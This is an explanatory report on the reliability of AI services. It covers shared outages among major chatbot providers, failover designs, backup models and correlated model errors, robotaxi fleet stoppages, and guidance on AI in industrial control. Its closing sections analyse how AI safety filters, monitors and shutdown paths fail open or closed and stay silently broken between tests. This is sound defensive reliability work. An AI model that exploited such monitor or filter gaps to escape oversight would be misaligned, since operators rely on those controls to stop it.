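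Chu and colleagues also looked at which services had outages on the same day. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, the chance that any other had one that day was over 80%. OpenAI's services were less closely linked. On days when ChatGPT had an outage, the OpenAI API had one 49% of the time. In the incident reports, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of the services studied.

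The researchers attribute this to weaker isolation between Anthropic's services, which is plausible. Differences between the companies' products may also contribute. Anthropic's chatbot, API and developer console all gave access to the same models, whereas one of OpenAI's four services was an image generator with its own model. The status pages rarely give enough detail to separate the two explanations, because only about 6% of the incident reports included a post-mortem.

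Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies, but in their counts ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days. About 3 shared days would be expected if the outages were independent. The numbers are small, and both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which would produce some overlap even without shared equipment. Two outages on the same day may also have been hours apart. Still, the data do not show that the two services fail independently, and Anthropic has since begun renting machines from a competitor.

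### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT were all down on the same morning, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual even though outages are common. The following times are Pacific, and most come from the companies' status pages:

| Time | Grok | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 | Fails | Errors begin on several models | Working |
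| 6:41 | Down | Anthropic says it has identified the cause | Working |
| 7:43 | Down | Errors continue | Routing error begins |
| 8:17 | Down | Errors continue | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | Down | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still affected | Incident still open |
| 9:16 | Down | Recovered | Incident still open |
| 9:55 | Down | Recovered | OpenAI declares the incident resolved |
| About 10:00 | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |

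Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok's outage lasted three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had failed. It apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them and did not disclose the cause of the failure.

Anthropic attributed Claude's errors to an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's to a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's status page also listed a second period of errors that day. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it attributed to the failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.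 Cursor's problems are a confirmed cascade from one company to another.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime, although a failure at a large cloud provider would have been the simplest explanation for all three outages. Cloudflare also said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

Many people suspected that Claude had failed because of the Memphis outage. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Claude's errors and Grok's began within minutes of each other. Chu and colleagues found that Claude averaged about one incident every five days. At that rate, the chance of an unrelated incident beginning within ten minutes of Grok's failure is about 1 in 350. Incidents cluster in working hours and may have become more frequent since 2024, so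 the real chance is probably higher, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation.

The pattern of recovery also fits a partial loss of capacity. Anthropic's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), at first listed models from the Mythos, Fable and Opus families as affected, then showed that most had recovered while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, so it could have moved some models to them. But a software fault could have produced the same pattern.

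Grok now runs on two newer data centres, Colossus 2 and 3, according to *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr that cites Bloomberg. They are more than ten miles from Colossus 1. If that was still the arrangement in September, a fault confined to one building would not explain both outages. The sites would have to share something else, such as a power supply, a network connection or SpaceXAI's control plane. A shared host is the most likely explanation for Claude's failure, but neither company has confirmed it, and the component the two services might have shared is unknown.

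ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to Memphis. OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Some users suggested instead that people who could not use Grok or Claude had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Such load transfers do happen, and the timing fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, but the reported symptoms fit a routing error better. An automatically written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) mentions 404 errors, which mean that a server cannot find the requested page. An overloaded server would more typically refuse requests or take too long to answer.

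Coincidence is also much more plausible for ChatGPT than for Claude. Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT had an incident about every four days, so the chance of one starting during Grok's 3.5 hours of downtime would be about 1 in 27. Extra traffic might still have exposed a weakness in the routing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI has since published an account of what happened on its side that morning. SpaceXAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published detailed accounts, so a customer who kept Claude as a backup for Grok still cannot tell whether both depended on the same equipment in Memphis.

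## What backups achieve for AI services

A backup for an AI service can be another machine in the same cluster, another data centre or another company's model. Each of these covers failures that the one before it cannot. A spare machine does not help when the whole data centre loses power, and a second data centre does not help when the provider sends a bad configuration to all its sites. But each also tends to cost more than the one before it and may differ more from what it replaces.

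### Inside a cluster

When one of the machines running a copy of a model fails, other copies can take new requests, but that copy's other machines sit idle and the conversations it was handling may lose their working memory.

This working memory, called the KV cache, stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of one) so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the cache for a 2,000-token conversation takes up about 260 megabytes.

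An operator can keep spare machines ready with the model loaded, but they are expensive and usually idle. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to use machines that are already working instead. In this system, each machine continually sends its conversations' working memory to a machine in another copy of the model. When a machine fails, its neighbours connect instead to a machine that holds the same part of the model in another copy. That machine then does both jobs until a replacement is ready.

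The researchers spread Llama-3.1-8B over four machines, each with one modest accelerator. They ran two copies on eight machines, then four copies on 16, and made one or two machines fail while simulated users sent questions. The baseline was TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, in which one dead machine puts its whole copy out of service. With eight machines and one failure, users waited this long on average for the first token of an answer:

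| Requests per second | Baseline | KevlarFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 74 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 158 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 8 | 1,003 seconds | 379 seconds |

At one request a second, the baseline's surviving copy could handle every request. At two requests a second, it fell behind and a queue formed, while KevlarFlow's seven remaining machines kept up. The paper's headline claim of a 379-fold improvement comes from this second load and applies only there. At eight requests a second, the cluster would have been overloaded even without a failure.

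KevlarFlow recovered in 29 to 35 seconds on average. Qian and colleagues call this a twentyfold improvement on the usual ten minutes, but they took that figure from another paper instead of measuring it. The two times also aren't directly comparable, because ten minutes is the time to restart a complete copy of the model, whereas KevlarFlow takes about 30 seconds to start working around the dead machine, which someone still has to replace. Copying the working memory added 2.3% to the average response time with eight machines and 4.0% with 16.

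The borrowed machine needs enough spare capacity to do the failed machine's work as well as its own. Qian and colleagues cite studies in which accelerators often ran at 50% to 60% of capacity. With two copies of the model running at 60%, the borrowed machine would be loaded to 120% of its capacity. With four copies, three machines would still hold that part of the model, and the load on each could be as low as 80%.

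In the eight-machine cluster, the borrowed machine is also the only one left with its part of the model, so it is a single point of failure for the whole service until the replacement arrives. The baseline is worse, because all four machines of the surviving copy are single points of failure.

The test covered a small model and machines that stopped cleanly. KevlarFlow might do worse if a particular request made the software crash, because it would pass that request to another machine, which could crash too.

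### Across sites

A second site can take over from a failed one only if it has the users' data, the model and enough accelerators to run it. Storing the model at every site costs little. Keeping copies of users' data up to date is harder because the data changes constantly. Copying each message to the second site before confirming it slows the service, but if the provider copies messages later, the most recent ones may be lost in a failure.

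The accelerators are the expensive part. Suppose a service needs 60,000 of them at its busiest time and must survive the loss of any one site:

| Number of sites | Accelerators at each | Total | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |

If an accelerator costs $30,000, the spares for three sites cost $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity. An ordinary web service needs the same proportion of spares, but its servers are cheaper and it can often rent more at short notice. When accelerators are scarce, a provider also gives up the income it could have earned by using the spares to serve customers or train its next model.

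Providers can reduce this cost by giving spare machines work that can wait, such as training, and interrupting it when a site fails. The changeover takes time because the machines have to save their training progress and load the model that customers use. A provider can also plan to reject some requests after a failure, or answer some with a smaller model.

Supporting services need backups too. OpenAI reported that some users had trouble with chats, attachments, file downloads and image moderation when a network failure cut off one region on 23 July 2026. A second site with plenty of accelerators would still give users errors if it depended on the first site for any of these functions.

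### Across providers

Companies that use several providers often send their requests through a gateway, or router, a program that forwards each request to one provider and tries another if the first returns an error or takes too long. The gateway has to translate between the providers' formats and needs a time limit for responses. If the limit is too short, the gateway cuts off long answers that were about to arrive, and if it is too long, the user may leave.

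Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe five ways in which gateways and the programs around them can fail:

| Failure | What happens | Does anything report an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tool requests | The model asks to use two tools at once, such as two file searches. The gateway gives both requests the same number, and the customer's program joins them into one garbled request. | Not until the next message |
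| Mixed conversations | Conversations running at the same time overwrite a shared record, so the backup model receives parts of the wrong one. | No |
| Stuck counter | The gateway counts requests in progress but does not subtract those that end in a provider error. It eventually reaches its limit and refuses everything. | Yes |
| Blocking health check | A routine check makes the whole gateway wait for a database. | Yes |
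| Retry storm | Programs that failed together retry together, which keeps the provider overloaded. | Yes |

The stuck counter is particularly bad for a backup system because provider errors, which the gateway is supposed to handle, disable it.

Three of the five cases come from bug reports for LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. Pandey and Singh found the other two in their own tests, and the mixed conversations came from a bug in their test software. Nearly all conversations kept their context after switching providers when five ran at a time, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at a time, although every request reported success. Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures like this are the most serious, which is plausible, but five hand-picked cases cannot show how common they are. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which has its own gateway.

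In *ContinuityBench* (2026), Pandey and Singh measured whether a backup model knows what the user said before the switch. They wrote 150 short conversations in which the user states a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and later asks about it. They simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at that question, so Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer it. Over five runs, Claude gave the correct fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last message.

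The zero result is weak evidence about existing gateways, because Pandey and Singh deliberately built that version to discard the history. They call it the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the second provider, and in the format they tested, each request contains the whole conversation. Context is more likely to be lost when the first provider stores the conversation and the customer's program sends only the newest message. They tested only synthetic text, with one failure per conversation, and did not test a provider failing halfway through an answer.

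They had also tried Google's Gemini as a backup. Its free tier accepted 15 requests a minute, and 100 conversations switched to it at once. The rejected requests all waited two seconds and tried again together, until the gateway crashed. The researchers recommend making each program wait about twice as long after every failure, plus a random amount, so that the retries spread out. This doesn't raise Gemini's limit, however. At 15 a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes, but the researchers' final settings allow five attempts in well under a minute. They left Gemini out of the final test.

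A large outage at one provider could overload another. If one provider has five times another's traffic and a fifth of its customers switch to the smaller one, the smaller provider's load doubles. A customer can pay the backup provider to reserve capacity, but then pays for it all year.

### How long two services are down together

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' own figures on 4 September 2026. Over the previous 90 days, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. Those figures mean about 467 minutes of downtime for ChatGPT and 778 for Claude. There are 129,600 minutes in 90 days, so if the failures were independent, both services would be expected to be down together for:

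0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 = 2.8 minutes

On 3 September, the routing error at OpenAI lasted from 14:43 to 15:17 UTC, according to Xinhua. Notebookcheck reports that Claude's main incident that day lasted from 13:26 to 16:16, so the two overlapped for 34 minutes. That is 12 times the total overlap expected for the whole 90 days.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because status pages often discount partial outages. In Chu and colleagues' older records, counting every minute of partial outages in full nearly doubled ChatGPT's downtime and tripled Claude's. If the same were true of the 2026 figures, the expected overlap would be about 16 minutes. Also, not everyone lost both services for those 34 minutes, because the routing error affected only some users and some of Claude's models kept working.

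The availability figures are also rough. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) says the figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a particular customer's experience may differ. Notebookcheck found Codex listed at 100% for the 90 days, although OpenAI had recorded errors in Codex on at least three days in that period.

One day is also too little evidence to reject the assumption that the services fail independently. An overlap of 34 minutes once every three years would average 2.8 minutes per 90 days, and 3 September attracted attention because several services failed together. A better reason to doubt independence is that providers may share data centres and networks owned by other companies. On 28 August, for example, Anthropic blamed an "upstream cloud provider" for problems with two of its products, according to Notebookcheck.

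A second provider can be valuable even if the two share some failures. If the 34 minutes were the only overlap in those 90 days, someone who could use either service would have lost 34 minutes instead of 467.

Gemini would have been a better backup that day, since Google reported no general outage. But International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* mentions that Google's developer service had trouble with newly created keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves. A company that waited until the outage to sign up might have received a key that did not work.

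### Backups that answer but do the job badly

An insurer might use a model to read claims and pick out the ones that need a human assessor. If the model's provider fails, the gateway switches to a second model, which answers every request. The insurer's monitoring shows a healthy service, but the second model may not pick out the claims that need an assessor.

The second model may assess claims differently, because the insurer's staff wrote and tested the instructions with the first one. It may write "urgent" where the next program in the process expects "high priority". If the first provider stores the customer's earlier letters, the second model will not have access to them. It may also lack a tool that the first provider supplied, such as a search of the insurer's policy documents, and guess the policy's terms.

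Safety settings may not carry over either. The second provider's filter might block a claim that describes a violent injury. Or the insurer might have set only the first provider's filter to remove medical details from answers.

If the backup handles 90% of the claims properly, using it for 467 minutes loses as much correct work as a 47-minute outage. That is longer than the 34 minutes of overlap on 3 September, and the errors may do more harm than an outage because nobody knows which claims went wrong. For a task like this, it might be safer to hold the claims until the first provider recovers.

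The insurer could send a small share of its claims to the second model every day and compare the results. This would show which tasks the backup can do and reveal latent failures, such as an expired key or a usage limit set too low. The insurer would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed its instructions or either provider changed its model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies also use a second model to check the first one's answers. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs gives reason to doubt that they do.

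Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

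Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A customer who picks the two best models may therefore get two that fail in similar ways.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are scored as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with the most accurate models. The figures also cover only cases where both models were wrong. They don't show how often a second model is wrong when the first is, which is also needed to judge how well it works as a check.

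Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Each question has three wrong answers, and a second model with the same accuracy answers them all as a check. If their errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on about 10 of the 100 and would choose the same wrong answer on about 3 of those. Now suppose the second model is wrong on 50 of the 100, because hard questions are hard for both models, and chooses the same wrong answer on 30 of those. The check still catches the other 70 errors, but it misses about ten times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

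Using more models does not necessarily solve this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested were wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across these questions.

Newer research suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one. The vote did worse partly because it weighted weak and strong models equally, so a vote among only the best few might do better.

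Models used as judges are also biased in predictable ways. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models, because they could not recognise the right answers to questions they got wrong. A company that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

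A second model is still worth using as a check if missing some errors is acceptable. Otherwise, a different kind of check is better. A program can run the code a model has written or redo its arithmetic, and a lawyer can compare its answer with the text of the law. These checks have their own faults, but they are less likely to share the model's errors.

### The gateway as a single point of failure

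A second provider protects against a broken login system or a bad configuration at the first. But if every request passes through one gateway, a failure of that gateway cuts off access to both providers.

The effect is largest for services that are already reliable. Notebookcheck's 90-day figures for the two companies' APIs were 99.94% for OpenAI and 99.5% for Anthropic. If failures are independent and the gateway always switches correctly, the expected downtime is:

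| Arrangement | Minutes down in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 648 |
| OpenAI alone | 78 |
| Both, through a gateway that never fails | 0.4 |
| Both, through a gateway available 99.95% of the time | 65 |
| Both, through a gateway available 99.9% of the time | 130 |

A gateway that is up 99.9% of the time increases downtime for a customer who could have used OpenAI alone. To reduce that customer's downtime, the gateway must be more reliable than OpenAI, the better of the two providers. An Anthropic customer gains from any of these gateways because Anthropic's downtime is much greater.

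Companies can run two gateways, but a shared defect or bad setting will stop both. A simpler protection is to let the customer's program contact one provider directly when the gateway does not respond. This bypass skips any checks the gateway performs, so the company must decide in advance which requests may use it.

Using two providers also means testing every change twice and trusting a second company with the data. It makes most sense when an hour's interruption is expensive and the task is simple enough for another model to do well. For work that can wait, a queue is cheaper and avoids relying on a backup that behaves differently.

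Notebookcheck suggests running a model on the customer's own hardware as a more dependable backup than a second subscription. Such a model is weaker than the best hosted ones, but it does not depend on any AI provider's login system, network or data centre. It may be good enough for a narrow task such as sorting messages, if requests can reach it without going through the gateway.

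## AI in control loops and the controls placed on AI

When AI helps control a machine, what the machine does when something fails matters as much as how well the AI normally works. A driverless car that stops at a junction immediately blocks other traffic, whereas an insurer's claims can usually wait if its AI model stops working. In incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan in 2025 and 2026, many robotaxis stopped in the road at the same time.

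### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The staff fell behind, and some cars had to wait for answers on already congested streets.

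Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. By the time of the San Francisco outage, it had more than 2,500 cars in several cities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that at 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. The article quotes text messages in which the mayor told the company's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but its chief executive did not confirm this to the mayor in the messages until after 8 p.m.

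GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that over the whole day Waymo cars stood still for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. That is roughly one long stop for every four dark signals crossed, although some cars may have been stuck in traffic instead of waiting for staff. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls.

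Waymo says the power cut was the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions. But the robotaxis made it worse, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some were blocking others. When that happens, staff may need to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

California's two robotaxi regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the stoppage. The DMV also said it was writing rules to ensure that remote drivers are safe, accountable and responsive.

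Waymo responded with a software update that gives all its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. The update addresses the cause of the surge but applies only to power cuts. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

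### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, but nobody was injured. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that, according to a traffic officer, at least 100 cars had stopped.

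One passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out of the car. Another was stuck on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, and told a local newspaper that he could not get through at all. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that his car drove itself to the side of the road after almost two hours.

Police put the stoppage down to a suspected "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Most of the other evidence suggests that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers:

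- Customer service told passengers that the problem was with the network.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication failure more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.
- A column in July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped as a precaution, but gave no source.

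The car that later drove itself to the roadside fits this explanation too, because its sensors and steering evidently still worked. Industry insiders suggested instead that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection might make a car fail such a check.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the stoppage. It had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Some users reported getting rides again in outer districts from August. But in late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the cars were doing road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, so the August rides may have been part of a limited trial.

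### What a fleet of cars shares

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stuck 0.1% of the time because of faults that affect only that car, such as a flat tyre, about one car will be stuck at any moment. If a hundred cars stop on the same evening, they almost certainly share a cause.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | City-wide power cut | Unknown |
| What the cars shared | Remote staff who answer their requests | Probably a network or cloud platform |
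| Effect | About 1,600 stops of two minutes or more | At least 100 cars stopped |
| Has the company explained the cause? | Yes | No |

The San Francisco case is more instructive because the cars could have stopped without anything at Waymo breaking. Suppose 500 cars share 12 remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. If a car normally needs help once an hour, the staff are busy about 70% of the time. A power cut then makes every car ask for help after 20 minutes of driving instead of 60. The staff can answer only 12 requests a minute, which is as many as 240 moving cars produce (240 / 20 = 12). The other 260 cars are stopped in the road, each for about 22 minutes at a time.

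In this example, tripling the number of requests per hour of driving is enough to stop more than half the fleet. The company would need at least 24 staff to keep nearly all the cars moving. It could also change the software so the cars send fewer requests, as Waymo did. This costs much less, but it is safe only if the cars choose correctly without help.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has called for the federal government to require backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. A second control room would help if the first lost power or its network connection. It would help with a surge in demand only if it had enough extra staff on duty, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

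The cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals that day, so the remote staff were not a single point of failure for driving. They came much closer to being one for keeping stopped cars out of the way of fire engines. If Wuhan's cars stopped because they lost their connection, they depended even more on one shared service.

China may soon require robotaxis to manage without such a service. According to ifeng, a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026 would require the car to respond reasonably by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails. The requirement is sound, but the cars will still share their software. In November 2026 the California DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after problems at construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). When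 every car has the same software, one car's mistake at roadworks can be a reason to take the others off the road, which is not normally the case with human drivers.

Both fleets also had the same weakness in their fallback, which was to stop. Stopping is sensible when one car meets a situation it can't handle on a quiet street, but it works much less well on an elevated road or when dozens of cars do it at once. An analyst using STPA, which examines when a command is unsafe, would check "stop" like any other command.

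### Guidance on AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical processes at sites such as factories, power stations and waterworks. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents.

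According to the guidance, small predictive models can run close to the machinery, for example to spot unusual vibrations in a pump. Language models are typically used in the business network, on data exported from the plant. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can generate plausible but false answers.

Suppose a waterworks wants an AI model to adjust its pumps to save electricity. Under the guidance, the operator should:

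- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- decide in advance how badly the model must perform before the plant switches back
- limit the model's active control of the pumps unless a person is involved
- list every AI component and everything that relies on one
- ask whether the supplier's product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud
- make sure that staff can turn off the AI features themselves

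The last three would help an engineer find single points of failure. If the pump controller, the leak detector and the maintenance schedule all use the same cloud model, the list will show it. The question about the cloud connection would also have been worth asking about the Wuhan cars.

CISA rightly warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can become serious before the operators notice it. A person who has to approve 300 pump settings a day will probably also stop checking them carefully. For fast processes, a limit the model cannot change, such as a maximum pressure enforced by a separate valve, protects better than a person who has to react in time.

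The manual fallback can also deteriorate. CISA notes that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. That loss would be a latent failure, which regular practice without the AI could reveal.

The guidance does not give failure rates, test intervals or a rule that no single AI failure may cause harm. An operator could therefore follow it and still have a dangerous shared dependency. The guidance covers so many industries that a common numerical limit would be hard to set, so each industry's own safety rules will have to supply these requirements.

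Nuclear regulation shows how difficult it may be to justify using AI in a safety system. The NRC's reviewers accept exhaustive testing for very simple devices, but such testing is impossible for a neural network that reads even a few dozen sensors. If an applicant relied on a conventional backup instead, the AI would contribute little to the safety case. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper that suggests judging each use of AI by how much harm its failure could do and how much autonomy it has. The paper offers advice to developers, but no set of tests that an AI safety system could pass to gain approval. Using AI to search documents or predict maintenance needs is easier to justify, provided that a mistake cannot disable a safety function.

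### Fail-open and fail-closed

Companies also put safeguards on AI models. A filter checks questions and answers for prohibited content, a monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, and a shutdown path lets someone stop the model. These safeguards protect against a model's failures as the low-water switch protects against a boiler's, and they can also fail.

If a filter fails open, requests pass through unchecked while it is out of action. If it fails closed, they are blocked. (Electricians use the words the other way round, because an open circuit stops the current. When the boiler's low-water switch opens its contacts and cuts off the burner, it is failing closed in the sense used here.)

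Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests an hour, and its filter would block 1 in 10,000 of them. The filter is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 hours a year:

| Design | Effect over a year |
|---|---|
| Fail-open | About 880 harmful requests get through |
| Fail-closed | About 8.8 million requests are refused, nearly all of them harmless |

To choose between them, let p be the fraction of requests that are harmful, h the cost of letting one through, and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Failing closed is better if:

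p × h > (1 − p) × c

If p is 1 in 10,000, failing closed is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does at least about 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. That is probably not true of a chatbot that occasionally produces a rude joke, but it could easily be true of a model that can delete a company's records or give useful help with a weapon. The formula assumes that harmful requests are no more common while the filter is down, which is a poor assumption if someone is trying to get past it.

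A customer who rents both a model and its filter needs to know whether the filter blocks content or lets it through when it fails. According to Microsoft's documentation for its AI platform, the filter runs both the question and the answer through classification models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Some users of OpenAI's models have received an error from the filter instead of its usual results. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user took the error to mean that no filtering had occurred, and another thought the problem also involved Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. If the first user was right, the filter let content through when it failed. A program that looks only for the word "blocked" will then continue as if the content had passed the filter. A forum post about an old model is weak evidence of how the service works today, so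 customers should check the current terms and test their own programs.

A filter can also fail while it is running normally. Microsoft says that it trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages and that their quality may vary in others. If a filter misses a threat in another language, the choice between fail-open and fail-closed makes no difference, because the filter has not stopped.

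If a hospital uses a model to help sort urgent cases and the model's filter fails, blocking every answer could delay treatment, and letting every answer through could spread mistakes. The hospital could instead send the cases to a nurse until the filter recovers. Similarly, a company could let its AI agent continue reading files but not change them. For the waterworks, the best response to a failed monitor is to return the pumps to the conventional controller.

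Shutdown paths can also be designed so that a failure either stops the model or leaves it running. The simplest design, in which someone sends a stop command, fails open because the model keeps running if the command does not arrive. If the command has to go through an overloaded control plane, the model may be as hard to stop as the monitoring service was in OpenAI's December 2024 outage.

The alternative is for the monitor to let the model run for, say, one minute at a time and to keep renewing that permission. If the monitor crashes, the model stops within a minute. Reactor protection systems similarly shut the reactor down when they lose power. With this design, however, every fault in the monitor interrupts the service. Stopping at once can also do damage if an agent has closed one valve and not yet opened another, so the designers need to decide what the agent must finish or undo before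 it stops.

### How long a failure stays hidden

A monitor that fails open can be out of action for weeks without anyone noticing. How long depends mainly on how often the operator tests it. The estimate for standby pumps, half the failure rate times the test interval, works for monitors too. If λ is the monitor's failure rate and τ the time between tests:

average unavailability ≈ λτ/2

If a monitor fails silently once in 1,000 days on average and the operator tests it every 30 days, its unavailability is 0.001 × 30 / 2, or 1.5%. With daily tests it is 0.05%. The approximation works well as long as the interval is much shorter than the average time to failure. The exact formula, for a constant failure rate and instant repairs, is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ):

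| Time between tests | Approximate unavailability | Exact unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 7 days | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 30 days | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 18% | 16% |
| 1,000 days | 50% | 37% |

Suppose a model does something ten times a year that the monitor needs to stop. With monthly tests, the monitor will be down when it is needed about once in seven years, and with daily tests, about once in 200 years. Daily tests would wear out a pump, but they do not wear out software, and each test may use almost no resources.

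The test has to check the right thing, however. A signal that says "still working" shows that the monitor's program is running, but not that it can recognise dangerous behaviour. Suppose the daily test catches 90% of the monitor's possible failures, and only a yearly review would find the other 10%. The unavailability is then:

(0.9 × 0.001 × 1 / 2) + (0.1 × 0.001 × 365 / 2) = 1.9%

This is worse than a monthly test that catches everything. A better daily test would send the monitor a harmless example of something it should flag, then check that the alarm reaches a person or that the model stops.

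The monitor is also down during repairs. If each repair takes two days, this adds 0.001 × 2, or 0.2%, four times the 0.05% from daily testing. An operator who knows that the monitor is broken can at least stop or restrict the model until the monitor works again.

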